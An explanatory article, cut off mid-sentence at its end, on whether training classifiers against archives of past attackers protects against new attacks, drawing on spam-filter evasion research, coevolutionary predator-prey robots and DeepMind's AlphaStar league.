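# Training classifiers against archives of past adversaries, and whether it protects against new attacks

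## How a classifier is trained on past attackers, and three ways to test it

A classifier is a program that sorts inputs into classes. A spam filter, for example, labels each email as legitimate or spam. A training procedure fits the sorting rule to many emails that people have already labelled. Phishing detectors and the guardrails that screen requests to chatbots work in much the same way. All of these classifiers face attackers who want them to get the answer wrong and will keep changing the input until they do.

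One response is to keep an archive, a growing collection of past attackers or the attacks they produced. The defender trains the classifier against the whole archive, runs new attackers against the updated classifier, adds them to the archive, and repeats the process. The idea comes from competitive evolution, a branch of computing in which populations of programs evolve against each other, and from game-playing AI, where a learner trains against frozen copies of earlier players. This training usually makes the classifier better at stopping the attackers in the archive, but the defender needs separate tests to find out whether it also gets better at stopping attackers outside it.

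### What a spam filter gets wrong

Biggio, Fumera and Roli (2017), in *Security Evaluation of Pattern Classifiers under Attack*, a paper that first appeared in a journal in 2014, work with a filter simple enough to write down. It checks an email for each word on a fixed list, and each word has a weight that comes out of training:

score = w₀ + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here xᵢ is 1 if word i occurs in the email and 0 otherwise. Words typical of spam get positive weights, and words typical of ordinary mail get negative ones. The constant w₀ shifts every score up or down. The filter lets the email through if the score is below zero and blocks it otherwise.

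An evasion is a spam email that gets through the filter, and the evasion rate is the share of spam that does. A false positive is a legitimate email that the filter blocks, and the false positive rate is the share of legitimate email that it blocks. Raising w₀ lowers the evasion rate but raises the false positive rate, because the filter then blocks more spam and more legitimate email.

A spammer who knows the weights can easily evade the filter. She can misspell a "bad" word, which turns a 1 into a 0, or add a "good" word, which turns a 0 into a 1. If she can make only twenty changes per email, her best plan is to go down the list from the heaviest weight to the lightest, making each change that lowers the score until she reaches twenty. On real email, 30 to 50 such changes got all the spam past each of the eight filters that Biggio and colleagues compared, although the eight had performed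 very similarly before the attack.

### The archive loop

In practice the two sides fall into what Biggio and colleagues call a reactive arms race. The spammer studies the filter and finds a way round it, the designer collects the new spam and retrains, and the spammer goes back to work. The archive loop is the same race with a memory:

1. Train the filter on labelled mail, both legitimate and spam.
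2. Let an attacker adapt to the filter.
3. Store the attacker, or the messages it produced, in the archive.
4. Retrain the filter on a mixture of legitimate mail and attacks from the whole archive.
5. Return to step 2 with the new filter.

The attacker in step 2 can be a real spammer, but the defender doesn't have to wait for one. Biggio and colleagues want designers to simulate the likely attacks themselves before release. This slows the race, because the real spammer then needs more time and skill to find a hole, but they don't claim that it ends the race.

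In step 3, it matters a good deal whether the defender stores old messages or the attackers that produced them. A filter trained on a fixed message can learn to block that message and little else. A stored attacker is a procedure that the defender can run again on the new filter to get new messages. *Adapting to Evolving Adversaries with Regularized Continual Robust Training* (Dai, Cianfarani and colleagues, 2025) uses stored procedures to train image classifiers, where an attack alters a picture so that the classifier mislabels it. The attacks that the defender knows at time t form a set K(t), which grows as researchers publish new ones, and training computes each attack afresh against the current model.

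The trainer can draw the mixture in step 4 in several ways. The simplest is to pick stored attackers at random. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* (2025), a comparison of training methods on simulated robots, includes a method that draws ten past opponents from the archive each round, with equal chances, and adds the best new one to the archive. Dai and colleagues also test a scheme that picks an attack more often the worse the model is doing against it, and another that trains on whichever known attack works best on each picture. The last scheme takes a lot of computation because the trainer has to run every known attack on every picture. Under any scheme, the mixture has to include legitimate mail, because a filter trained only on attacks could get a perfect score by blocking everything.

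The loop can be useful even if it doesn't stop new attacks when they first appear. Dai and colleagues set two limits on the defender's loss, a strict one for attacks it has known for a while and a looser one for a short grace period after a new attack appears. By this standard, a good defence resists new attacks tolerably well, learns to handle them quickly, and still resists old attacks while it learns.

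### Why the old attackers stay in

Training on only the newest attacker takes less computation, but the filter may lose what it had learned about earlier attackers, and the defender can end up cycling through the same defenses. Miconi's doctoral thesis on artificial evolution, *The Road to Everywhere* (2007), discusses the underlying problem of intransitivity, in which A can beat B and B can beat C without A beating C, as in rock-paper-scissors.

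A defender who trains only against the latest spammer can end up going in a circle. Filter 1 stops spammer 1, who misspells words. Spammer 2 gets past filter 1 by pasting in good words. The defender then trains filter 2 on spammer 2 only, and it catches the pasted words but no longer the misspellings. Spammer 1's trick works again, so the defender goes back to something like filter 1. An archive prevents this particular cycle because filter 2 is trained on both spammers at once.

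This forgetting does occur in image classifiers. When Dai and colleagues took a classifier trained against one kind of attack and continued training it only on a new kind, it became less resistant to the original kind.

But keeping every past attacker leaves less training for new ones. If the archive holds 100 attackers and the trainer draws them with equal chances, the newest gets 1% of the training, and that share shrinks as the archive grows. Miconi calls this "ossification", because the opposition gets closer and closer to being fixed. He describes experiments in which individuals that evolved against an archive of past champions got better at beating their ancestors but sometimes lost to individuals that evolved without one.

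### Local, historical and global progress

To say that a new filter is better than the old one, you have to say against whom. Miconi distinguishes three kinds of progress on exactly this point. In terms of spam:

- Local progress: the new filter does better than its predecessors against the spammers who are active now.
- Historical progress: it does better than they do against all the spammers met so far.
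- Global progress: it does better than they do against all possible spammers, including those whom nobody has met.

An archive keeps past spammers among the current ones, so it turns local progress into historical progress almost automatically. Miconi points out that nothing similar can guarantee global progress, because it would have to include opponents that nobody knows about, which is absurd. We can only look for conditions under which historical progress also brings global progress.

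There is a decent argument that training against past attackers should often protect against new ones. *Global progress in competitive co-evolution* argues that a learner that has to beat a growing number of old opponents is pushed to find strategies that work in general, because it becomes harder to fit in a separate trick for each opponent. The article expects this result but says the archive does not guarantee it.

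Here is a hypothetical case where the expectation fails. Suppose there are 100 feasible ways to disguise spam, and the archive holds ten of them. Filter A stops eight of the ten and 60 of the other 90. Filter B stops nine of the ten and 30 of the other 90. Anyone who judges by the archive will replace A with B, and will then stop 39 methods instead of 68.

An archive that never discards anything is guaranteed to rule out such cases only under some ways of adding up wins and losses, according to a result by Ficici, another coevolution researcher, which Miconi reports. If "better" means a better average score, there is no guarantee, even with a perfect memory. There is one if the aim is a Nash equilibrium, which here means a mixture of strategies that is a best reply to itself, but the defender then has to keep every opponent, constantly compare against all of them, and accept a defence that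 picks its strategy at random from the mixture. The usual way of grading a spam filter has no such guarantee, because an evasion rate is an average score.

Historical progress still has some value as evidence. Miconi grants that an individual that beats every past opponent is probably better overall than one that beats none. But he warns that smaller differences between individuals may give no information about how they would perform against opponents they haven't faced.

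### Three tests

Archive evasion is the evasion rate of the attackers already in the archive. It is easy to measure and shows whether the filter has learned the archived attacks. But Miconi compares this kind of evidence to the well-known statistical mistake of using the training set as the test set. *Risk Analysis and Design Against Adversarial Actions* (2025) explains formally that the error on attacked training data is not an effective measure of the risk from an adversary, because the predictor can overfit, meaning it fits the particular examples instead of the pattern behind them. The paper also derives upper and lower bounds that correct for overfitting and hold for any distribution of data. The calculation requires a specified adversary, however, so it doesn't help with attacks that nobody has thought to specify.

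Held-out evasion is the evasion rate of existing attacks that the defender kept out of training. How informative it is depends on which attacks the defender left out. Suppose a spammer has produced 1,000 emails with one misspelling trick, and the defender trains on 800 and tests on 200. A low evasion rate on the 200 shows that the filter has learned that trick, but is little evidence that it would catch others. Leaving out a whole attack family, meaning all the attacks that share one method, is a harder test. Biggio and colleagues make a more basic criticism of the usual practice of splitting one collection at random. They object that it assumes future data will resemble the collection, when a spammer who adapts will make sure it doesn't.

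Coevolution has its own version of the held-out test. Miconi tests champions against opponents from separate evolutionary runs, which have had no influence on each other. He tried this on simulated creatures that compete for control of a box. Several champions had a perfect record against opponents from their own run. Against a pool of 150 opponents, most of them from another run, two of these champions beat nearly everyone, while others scored much lower.

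Fresh-attacker evasion is the evasion rate of an attacker built or trained against the finished filter. The defender freezes the filter before the attacker starts looking for a way through. This test comes closest to what a determined spammer does, but it is also the easiest to run badly, because an attacker who makes little effort will make the filter look better than it is. The result is therefore meaningful only with a description of the attacker. Biggio and colleagues ask for her goal, what she knows about the filter, and what she can change.

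### An average against a maximum

Write E(f, a) for the evasion rate of attack a against filter f. If the archive holds the attacks a₁ to aₙ, then

archive evasion = [E(f, a₁) + E(f, a₂) + … + E(f, aₙ)] / n

This is an average over a known list. The fresh attacker is after something else:

fresh-attacker evasion = the maximum of E(f, a) over all a in F

where F is the set of all feasible attacks, every way of altering spam that still leaves it useful to the spammer. Nobody can search all of F. A real test reports E(f, a) for the best attack that the tester found, and this is a lower bound on the maximum. When a tester fails to get through, the filter may be strong or the tester may be weak, and the number by itself doesn't say which.

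A low average only loosely bounds the worst case inside the archive. With 50 stored attackers and an average of 2%, one attacker could get through every time while the other 49 never do. The average gives no bound for attacks outside the archive, because they are not included in it. E(f, a) for an unseen attack could rise from 0% to 100% without changing archive evasion.

A classifier also does worse if the attacker can choose a method separately for each message. If two methods each get a different half of the spam through, each has an evasion rate of 50%, but a spammer who picks the right one for each email gets everything through. *Understanding the Error in Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2021) shows how large this effect can be in image classifiers. It counts a classifier as robust on an image only if the classifier gets all 660 altered versions of the image right. Five defences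 all had an average accuracy above 0.690 under attack, but the one that had seemed the most robust scored 0.003 on the strict count. The average hid this weakness even though all the attacks were on the tester's own list.

For attacks that were not on the list, the classic demonstration is by Uesato, O'Donoghue and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks*. They note that testing with any particular attacker tends to underestimate the true risk, and they call the gap the model's "obscurity" to that attacker. Some image defences stop attackers that follow the gradient (the direction in which a small change to the picture does most harm) merely by making the gradient useless. Uesato and colleagues used an attacker that doesn't need the gradient. It makes small random changes to the picture and uses the resulting changes in the classifier's output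 to decide what to try next. One defence's accuracy under attack fell from 75% to below 10%, and another's fell from 75% to 0%. For adversarial training, in which the trainer recomputes attacks against the current model throughout, the paper reports only that accuracy fell below its original 47%. These are old results on pictures, but the reasoning applies to any classifier whose designer picked the attackers for the test.

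A defender can of course train on a maximum instead of an average. Dai and colleagues compare both objectives:

average objective: the mean loss over all examples and all attacks in K(t)

maximum objective: the mean, over all examples, of the loss under the worst attack in K(t)

The maximum objective deals with the stored attacker that always gets through and with the spammer who switches between stored methods. But it takes the maximum only over K(t), the attacks already known, and F also contains attacks outside K(t).

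To say anything about an unknown attack, one has to add an assumption that ties it to the known ones. Dai and colleagues prove a bound of this type. Call the classifier's raw outputs, before it settles on a label, its logits. Under some conditions on the loss function, and with high probability, the loss under attack 1 exceeds the loss under attack 2 by no more than

M × (average of d₁ + d₂) + D

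where d₁ and d₂ are the furthest that each attack can push the logits of an example, M is a constant that reflects how sharply the loss responds to the logits, and D is a sampling error that shrinks as the number of examples grows. So if neither attack can move the outputs far, success against one does carry over to the other. This is a useful thing to know, and it suggests a training method: penalise large movements of the logits. In the experiments of Dai and colleagues this penalty raised accuracy against the worst of three attacks by 5.48%. Yet d₁ belongs to the new attack, and the defender cannot calculate it before knowing what that attack is allowed to do. A spammer with a truly new method may have a very large d₁.

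### An invented example

In a hypothetical example, the stored attackers evade a filter 2% of the time after many rounds of the archive loop. Someone then builds a new attack against the finished filter, which evades it 45% of the time. What evasion rate should the filter's owner expect?

It depends on who is sending the spam. If 70% of future attacks reuse stored methods and 30% use the new one, then

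0.70 × 2% + 0.30 × 45% = 1.4% + 13.5% = 14.9%

If the attacker chooses freely, he uses the new method every time and the answer is 45%. It may be higher, since somebody could still find a better method.

Training on the archive helps when spammers often reuse old methods. Suppose that before training, the stored methods evaded the classifier 20% of the time and the new one 45%, the same as after training. Expected evasion was then 0.70 × 20% + 0.30 × 45% = 27.5%. Training nearly halved that rate, and all the improvement came from spammers who reuse old methods. It didn't help against a spammer free to choose any method, who could use the new one and still evade the classifier 45% of the time.

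The 70% is also the least certain number in the calculation, because it depends on spammers' habits. Once the filter stops the old methods from working, spammers have a strong incentive to switch to the one that still does. If the share of reused methods drops from 70% to 40%, expected evasion rises from 14.9% to 27.8%, even if the filter stays the same.

### Equal false positive rates

These comparisons all assume that the filters block the same share of legitimate mail. Otherwise, an evasion rate means very little, since a filter that blocks every email has an evasion rate of zero.

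In a less extreme (and again invented) case, an old filter has an evasion rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 0.1%, and its retrained successor has 4% and 1%. In an office that receives 10,000 legitimate emails a day, the old filter wrongly flags 10 of them and the new one 100. The retraining may have made the filter better at telling spam from legitimate email, or it may only have made it more likely to flag any email, which the owner could have done without retraining by raising w₀. Retraining on attacks can easily have this second effect. If the archive is full of spam with pasted-in good words, the filter learns to treat those words as weaker evidence that an email is legitimate, and ordinary emails that depended on them become more likely to be flagged.

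Biggio and colleagues consider false positives much more harmful than missed spam, and they grade their spam filters by how much spam each one catches at false positive rates between 0% and 10%. They also test an identity check that uses face and fingerprint, fixed at a setting where it accepts 90% of genuine users. At that setting, it accepts 0.1% of ordinary impostors, 10% of impostors with a perfect copy of the genuine user's face, and about 70% of those with a perfect copy of the fingerprint. Genuine users are accepted at the same rate in all three cases, so the whole difference is due to the attack.

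After each round of retraining a spam filter, the tester adjusts the cut-off until the false positive rate on legitimate mail not used in training is back at the agreed level. The tester then measures archive evasion, held-out evasion and fresh-attacker evasion at that cut-off.

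## Predator and prey robots: progress against past opponents and against new ones

In 1997 Rosin and Belew proposed a "hall of fame" for competitive evolution. At the end of each generation, the trainer permanently adds a copy of the best individual to the hall, and later generations compete against these past champions as well as each other. In some versions each new individual faces the whole hall, which takes longer every generation, and in others it faces a random sample. The aim was to stop populations from cycling between a few odd strategies, a tendency that Stanley and Miikkulainen describe in *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011).

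In 1998 Nolfi and Floreano evolved robots that chase and robots that flee. Miconi and Channon report in *Analysing co-evolution among artificial 3D creatures* that, in some circumstances, robots evolved with a hall of fame, an archive of past opponents, lost to those evolved without one. Simione and Nolfi (2019) suggest a reason in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*. A robot that has to do well against a growing number of old opponents may settle early on a strategy that small changes can't improve, even though much better strategies exist. The hall of fame then fills with variations on a few opponents, and later robots overfit to them.

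### The chase

Nolfi returned to the problem in *Global progress in competitive co-evolution*, written with Pagliuca and published in January 2025. Two simulated round robots, each 17 cm across, move in a walled arena of 3 by 3 metres. The predator tries to touch the prey as soon as possible, and the prey tries to delay this. An episode lasts at most 1,000 steps, or 100 seconds. The prey's score is the fraction of the 1,000 steps that it survives, and the predator's score is one minus that, so a capture at step 300 gives the prey 0.3 and the predator 0.7. The prey can drive slightly faster, which keeps either side from always winning.

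Each robot has a small neural network with 25 internal units, which turns readings from a camera and other sensors into wheel movements. Evolution adjusts the strengths of the network's connections. In each generation, the program makes 40 slightly altered copies of a parent, tests each copy against ten opponents, and shifts the parent in the direction of the copies that did well. Each shift also includes part of the previous ones, so earlier opponents still slightly influence the robots even without an archive.

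The four methods compared differ mainly in where the ten opponents come from. Each method had ten independent runs of 75 billion simulation steps, so none had the advantage of more training.

### Four ways to choose opponents

The first method, Archive, is the hall of fame with ten opponents drawn at random in each generation. Nothing ever leaves the archive.

Maxsolve* is a variant of an algorithm that de Jong published in 2005. It stores at most 25,000 champions on each side. To weed out the poor ones, it compares the stored robots' average scores against opponents from ten phases of the run. One robot "dominates" another if it scores at least as well in every phase. Once the archive is full, the program deletes a dominated robot in each generation.

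Archive* runs ten populations in parallel. All ten add their champions to one shared archive and draw their opponents from it. Separate populations are likely to find different strategies, so the archive should contain more varied opponents.

Generalist, which Simione and Nolfi had introduced earlier, has no archive. It maintains 80 predators and 80 prey. Every 20 generations, it picks ten predators at random and trains copies of them against the ten prey that do best against them. It then tests the trained copies against all 80 prey, including the 70 they didn't train against. A copy enters the population only if it outperforms one of the worst predators on this wider test. A copy that has learned to beat its ten training opponents but has become worse against the other prey will usually be rejected. The prey go through the same procedure.

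### Testing against opponents from the future and from other runs

To estimate global progress, Nolfi and Pagliuca use two kinds of opponents that a robot hasn't trained against.

The first kind of opponent comes from later in the same run. A master tournament, a method from Nolfi and Floreano's 1998 work, takes robots from different points in a run, here the start and ten later phases, and plays all the predators against all the prey. A predator from the middle of the run faces prey from the past, which are used to measure historical progress, and prey from the future, which didn't exist when it evolved. If later predators do better than earlier ones against future prey, this suggests global progress but doesn't prove it, because the future prey descend from the ones the predators trained with.

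A master tournament can also show where a population went wrong. Miconi and Channon ran one on creatures that compete for a cube, using roughly every tenth champion from a run of 500 generations. The creatures trained without an archive, only against the other side's current champion. Around generation 110, one population had a champion that could beat every opponent in the tournament, including those from later generations. But a specialist that scored even better against the current opponent replaced it. The other population then took the lead by evolving a counter-strategy that the discarded champion would have beaten.

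The second kind of opponent comes from separate runs, as in Miconi's tests. Researchers call a test against such opponents a cross-test. Nolfi and Pagliuca took one champion predator and one champion prey from the end of each of the 40 runs and played every predator against every prey, so each predator faced one prey from its own run and 39 from other runs. The equivalent for a spam filter would be a held-out test.

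### What the forty runs found

The table gives the average scores in this cross-test. The last column, from the master tournaments, shows how far back in the run the final robots did better and better as their opponents got older.

| Method | Predators' score | Prey's score | Steady improvement against older opponents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Archive | 0.282 | 0.511 | last 4 of 10 phases |
| Maxsolve* | 0.335 | 0.552 | last 4 of 10 phases |
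| Archive* | 0.415 | 0.613 | last 3 (predators) or 5 (prey) |
| Generalist | 0.572 | 0.720 | all 10 phases |

Generalist's predators scored about twice as high as Archive's against the same 40 prey. Generalist's lead over each of the other methods is statistically significant for both predators and prey, and so is Archive*'s lead over Archive. The difference between Maxsolve* and Archive is not statistically significant.

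Nolfi and Pagliuca also rank Archive* above Maxsolve* in their conclusion, but the evidence for this is weaker. In a separate set of cross-tests, they compared the methods in pairs, measuring how much better one method's robots did against the other method's opponents than against opponents from their own method. Archive* predators gained 0.04 against Maxsolve* prey (p = 0.112), and Archive* prey gained 0.12 against Maxsolve* predators (p = 0.044). Neither result met the significance threshold of 0.0167, which was corrected for multiple comparisons. Generalist prey, by comparison, gained between 0.23 and 0.27 against the predators of the other three methods, with p-values of 0.001.

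According to the abstract, all four methods lead to global progress in the long term, but only Generalist produces it "during evolution". The master tournaments show how both claims can be true. Under all four methods, later robots did better than earlier ones against future opponents in most cases. But under Archive, Maxsolve* and Archive*, the robots got worse in some phases, though they got better in more. Only Generalist's robots improved in every phase. That result is an average of ten runs, so a single Generalist run may have had setbacks that the average hides.

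The evidence for progress over time also comes entirely from tests against opponents from the same run. The cross-tests with independent opponents used only the final champions, so their results can be used to rank the methods but not to tell whether a method's robots improved during a run.

If the same setbacks occur when a real classifier is trained in an archive loop, a defender who stops after an arbitrary round may get a classifier that does worse against new attackers than the one from the previous round.

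Even the best robots had weaknesses. Two of the Generalist predators scored at least 0.5 against 29 of the 30 champion prey from the other three methods. But another generally good Generalist predator started spinning harmlessly on the spot when one particular prey moved back and forth. That prey came from a different run, so it hadn't developed the trick against this predator. Nolfi and Pagliuca didn't run the fresh-attacker test, which would have meant freezing a champion and evolving a new opponent against it. Since a pool of only 40 existing prey was enough to expose a weakness like this, an opponent evolved for the purpose might well find others.

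### Does the held-out check make the difference?

Generalist differs from the other methods in several ways. It has 80 parents on each side, keeps no archive, and checks new robots against opponents they haven't trained on. The comparison doesn't show which of these matters most. Simione and Nolfi came closer to isolating the effect of the check in earlier experiments, because they ran three versions of the same algorithm, always with 80 predators and 80 prey. They ran each version five times, for 150,000 generations each time.

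The full version sorts the opponents into ten groups by which robots they are vulnerable to, and trains against the best opponent in each group. After 100 generations, it ranks the 80 old robots and the ten new ones by their results against all 80 opponents, with more weight on strong opponents, and keeps the best 80. A simplified version drops the grouping and the weighting but still tests the robots against all 80 opponents. A "vanilla" version trains against all 80 opponents, so it has no unused opponents left for testing.

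The vanilla robots made neither historical nor global progress, even though they trained against eight times as many opponents at once. Both versions with the check made both kinds of progress. At the end of the full version's runs, predators scored about 0.25 against the prey of their own time and about 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The full version's robots also outperformed the simplified version's in cross-tests, so choosing varied opponents and giving more weight to strong ones seems to have helped.

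Global progress didn't last as long as historical progress, however. In the full version, predators showed significant historical progress until generation 130,000 but significant global progress only until generation 80,000. For prey, the figures were 140,000 and 120,000. The simplified version had a similar gap. With only five runs, the statistical test could easily have missed small improvements, so global progress may have slowed rather than stopped. Still, for some 50,000 generations, the predators' results against old prey showed continuing progress that their results against the final prey did not confirm.

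### When a sample of opponents misleads

All these methods select robots by their scores against a sample of opponents, although the aim is a good score against all opponents. Researchers call the score against the sample subjective fitness and the score against all opponents objective fitness. The objective fitness correlation (OFC) is the correlation between the two across a population. At an OFC of 1, the sample is as good a guide as the full set of opponents. At 0, the two scores have no linear relationship, and below 0, robots that score better against the sample tend to score worse against all opponents. *Objective fitness correlation* (2007), which introduced the measure, reports that OFC varies substantially during a run and tends to be high when objective fitness is rising.

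The OFC can't be calculated for robots or spam filters, because nobody can list all their opponents. *A Comparison of Evaluation Methods in Coevolution* (Yo and de Jong, 2019) therefore used a puzzle small enough to test completely. It has nine cells, each on or off. A rule repeatedly updates every cell based on the states of that cell and its neighbours, and a good rule eventually puts all the cells into the state that most of them had at the start. Nine cells have 2⁹ = 512 possible starting patterns. During training, 100 rules faced 64 patterns at a time, and the patterns evolved to be hard for the rules.

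The OFC started high because the first 64 patterns were a random sample of the 512, then fell as the patterns evolved and became less representative. In individual runs it was negative for some generations, which means selection favoured rules that did worse on the full set.

Yo and de Jong compared four scoring methods. The best one based 70% of a pattern's score on how many rules it defeated and 30% on how well it told rules apart. A pattern distinguishes two rules if one solves it and the other doesn't, and it got more credit for distinctions that few other patterns made. They scored the rules in the same way. This method had a higher OFC than the other three and produced better rules, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰ for every comparison. Those p-values exaggerate the certainty because they treat successive generations as independent evidence, although each generation grows out of the last.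 With only 64 patterns at a time, the rules improved about as fast per generation as they did in a run that used all 512.

The saving didn't carry over to a second puzzle, deciding whether a string of bits contains an odd number of ones. The same scoring method was again the best of the four, but testing on every case did better, and the OFC showed no clear pattern.

### Archive size, variety and held-out selection

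The robot results give little evidence that a bigger archive is better. A generation of Archive takes at most 40 × 10 × 1,000 = 400,000 steps for each side, or 800,000 for both. A budget of 75 billion steps therefore allows more than 90,000 generations, and as many stored champions on each side. Maxsolve* kept at most 25,000 and scored slightly higher, though not significantly, so most of the old champions seem to have been unnecessary. But when Nolfi and Pagliuca tried different limits on the size of Maxsolve*'s archive, they got the best results with relatively large ones.

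*The challenge of accurate evaluation*, a page on de Jong's website, describes a proof that for any given set of candidates, a limited set of opponents can evaluate them exactly as well as all possible opponents would. In a tiny version of Nim, for example, five second-player strategies are enough to work out how each first-player strategy does against all nine distinct ones. But the proof applies to a given set of candidates, so when training produces a new one, the old opponents may no longer be enough. The proof also doesn't identify which attacks are missing.

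There is better evidence that a varied archive helps. A generation of Archive* takes ten times as many steps as a generation of Archive, so Archive* runs for only about a tenth as many generations. But it stores ten times as many champions in each generation, so the two archives end up about the same size. Both methods draw ten opponents at random. The main difference is that Archive*'s champions come from ten lineages. Archive* did significantly better, even though each lineage had fewer generations to evolve. Some of its lead may not be due to variety, though, because a run with ten populations has more robots from which to pick a final champion.

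This suggests that a spam filter would benefit more from training on 1,000 attacks from ten unrelated methods than on 1,000 successive refinements of one method. Stanley and Miikkulainen point out, however, that progress must eventually stop if the space of possible strategies is fixed, no matter how well the trainer selects opponents. They therefore let their robots' networks grow during evolution, whereas the networks in Nolfi and Pagliuca's comparison all stayed at 25 internal units.

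Held-out selection has the strongest support of the three, and it can require relatively few extra episodes. Over 20 generations, Generalist trains its ten predators for 10 × 40 × 10 × 20 = 80,000 episodes. Running all 80 predators against all 80 prey, and then the ten trained copies against all 80 prey, adds 7,200 episodes, or 9%, if each pair meets once. A filter's owner could do something similar by training on some attack families and adopting the retrained filter only if it also did better on families left out of that round.

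The families used for that decision would no longer be a clean test. Results against Generalist's 70 left-out opponents help determine which robots survive, and some of those opponents become training partners in later rounds, so over many rounds the population can adapt to them too. This is why Nolfi and Pagliuca needed champions from separate runs to compare the methods. The filter's owner would likewise need a third group of attacks that had not influenced the training or the choice of filter.

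## The StarCraft league: training against past players and dedicated exploiters

AlphaStar, a program that the AI company DeepMind built to play the video game StarCraft II, trained against an archive of past players and against exploiters, which were players trained only to find weaknesses in one particular opponent. No robot in Nolfi and Pagliuca's experiments had this as its sole task.

StarCraft II players gather resources, build armies and try to destroy each other. Each player picks one of three races (Terran, Protoss or Zerg) with different units and buildings, and sees only the parts of the map near their own units. Each type of army beats some types and loses to others, so a program that learns only by playing itself can cycle through the same strategies, as in rock-paper-scissors. According to *AlphaStar* (2019), DeepMind's announcement of the results, training against a mixture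 of all past versions didn't produce strong players either. DeepMind compares exploiters to friends who help someone practise by exposing her flaws, and who don't have to beat everyone else.

### Main agents and exploiters

*Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues, 2019) describes the league in full. Every agent starts as a copy of a neural network that learned to imitate human players from 971,000 recorded games. It then improves by reinforcement learning, playing games and shifting towards the choices that lead to wins. From time to time, the training program saves a frozen copy of an agent to the league's archive, and that copy never learns again.

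Twelve agents learn at the same time:

- The three main agents, one for each race, are the ones that DeepMind wanted to end up with. The league adds a frozen copy of each main agent every 2 billion steps, and main agents never reset.
- The three main exploiters play only against the main agents and their past versions. A main exploiter enters the archive once it beats all three main agents in more than 70% of games, or after 4 billion steps if it never gets that far. It then resets to the imitation network and starts again.
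- The six league exploiters play against all the frozen players, looking for strategies that beat the whole league. A league exploiter enters the archive once it beats every player in more than 70% of games, or after 2 billion steps. It then has a 25% chance of a reset.

A main agent plays 35% of its games against the current main agents and 50% against all types of past players. The other 15% are against past main exploiters and old main players that it can no longer beat. If none of these are still hard for it to beat, it uses those games for self-play too. After 44 days, the archive held almost 900 players.

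Exploiters can win with tricks that many other opponents would stop. Across the league, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3,000,000 rock-paper-scissors cycles that included at least one exploiter, but only about 200 among main agents alone.

### Choosing the hardest opponents

When a main agent plays against the archive, the league picks the opponent by a rule called prioritized fictitious self-play. If the agent beats frozen player B with probability x, the chance of picking B is

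f(x) / (the sum of f over all the candidates)

where f(x) = (1 − x)^p by default. The exponent p controls how strongly the rule favours hard opponents. With p = 2 and three candidates, the shares are:

| Agent's win rate against the candidate | (1 − x)² | Share of games |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.01 / 1.07 = 1% |
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 / 1.07 = 23% |
| 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.81 / 1.07 = 76% |

With p = 1, the shares would be 7%, 33% and 60%. In both cases, an opponent that the agent always beats gets no games.

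This rule reduces the dilution that Miconi calls ossification. Suppose an archive holds 100 opponents, and the agent beats the 99 older ones 95% of the time and a new exploiter 10% of the time. With p = 2, the exploiter gets 0.81 / (99 × 0.0025 + 0.81), or 77% of the games, instead of the 1% it would get if all opponents were equally likely to be chosen. Vinyals and colleagues describe the rule as a smooth approximation to maximising the agent's worst result instead of its average. As with the maximum objective of Dai and colleagues, the worst result is taken only over opponents already in the archive.

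But a weak agent learns little from an opponent that nearly always beats it. Main exploiters and struggling main agents therefore use f(x) = x(1 − x), which favours opponents at about their own level. The same three candidates are then chosen 21%, 58% and 21% of the time.

### What past players and exploiters each add

Vinyals and colleagues measured each part's contribution by training smaller versions of the league with some parts removed. These runs used one map and one race, Protoss, and lasted 10 billion steps. The table compares ways of choosing opponents when there are no exploiters. Elo is a rating based on wins and losses, here against a separate set of test agents. The last column gives an agent's lowest win rate against any of its own past versions, averaged over training.

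| Opponents in training | Elo | Lowest win rate against past versions |
|---|---|---|
| Past players, equal chances | 1,143 | 69% |
| Past players, prioritized | 1,273 | 70% |
| Self-play only | 1,519 | 46% |
| Half self-play, half prioritized past players | 1,540 | 71% |

Training only on past players produced a much weaker agent than training with no archive. Adding past players to self-play raised the Elo by just 21 points but the lowest win rate by 25 percentage points. So the archive prevented forgetting but had little effect on results against the test agents.

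Adding main exploiters raised the main agent's Elo from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters as well raised it to 1,824. Vinyals and colleagues also compared whole populations by letting each side choose its best mixture of players. The score on this measure rose from 6% with main agents only to 35% with main exploiters and 62% with both kinds of exploiter.

The Elo gain may be partly due to the choice of test agents. They included 17 agents trained for validation and 40 early players from the full league, 20 of which were league exploiters. An agent that had practised against league exploiters therefore faced familiar kinds of opponents. Exploiters also need a lot of hardware, since each one in the full league used as much as a main agent.

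### Unseen strategies and human opponents

The 17 validation agents were the main test of robustness to unseen opponents. Vinyals and colleagues trained them separately, without exploiters, to follow hand-picked human strategies such as early flying units or a "cannon rush", an early attack with defensive cannons built near the enemy base. Each played 160 games against the main agents at different points in training. The share of validation agents that the main agents beat in more than 80 games rose steadily over the 44 days. (The figure's caption has the winners the wrong way round, but the axis label and the main text agree on this reading.)

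This is a held-out test, but it isn't especially far from the training conditions. The main agents had also practised strategies drawn from human games, and the validation agents didn't adapt to the finished main agents.

AlphaStar also played people on the game's official online server, where it was rated above 99.8% of ranked players. The imitation network alone was rated above 84%. But AlphaStar used anonymous accounts, so opponents had little chance to study it, and Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that these games don't directly measure how exploitable it would be in repeated play. Grzegorz Komincz, a professional who had lost a series to an earlier version, said in DeepMind's announcement that he could still spot some weaknesses.

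### The theory behind the league

The league approximates methods from game theory whose proofs cover finite two-player zero-sum games, in which each side has a limited number of strategies and one side's gain is the other's loss. Spam filtering is not zero-sum, because a wrongly blocked email hurts the recipient without helping the spammer. A best response is the strategy that does best against a given opponent or mixture of opponents. A strategy's exploitability is how much worse it does against its best response than optimal play would, so an equilibrium strategy has zero exploitability.

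In fictitious play, which George Brown proposed in 1951, each player repeatedly chooses a best response to all the opponent's past choices, weighting them equally. Julia Robinson proved in the same year that the frequencies of the players' choices converge to an equilibrium in any finite two-player zero-sum game. In rock-paper-scissors, a player who responds only to the last move cycles through paper, scissors and rock forever. With fictitious play, the player still switches between them, but less and less often, and the frequency of each move approaches one third.

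The proof covers only the mixture. The latest choice is always a single move (rock, paper or scissors), and another move always beats it. A defender who releases only the newest classifier therefore can't claim this guarantee, even if every step of the training was perfect.

The double oracle algorithm, which McMahan and colleagues published in 2003, adds strategies only when it needs them:

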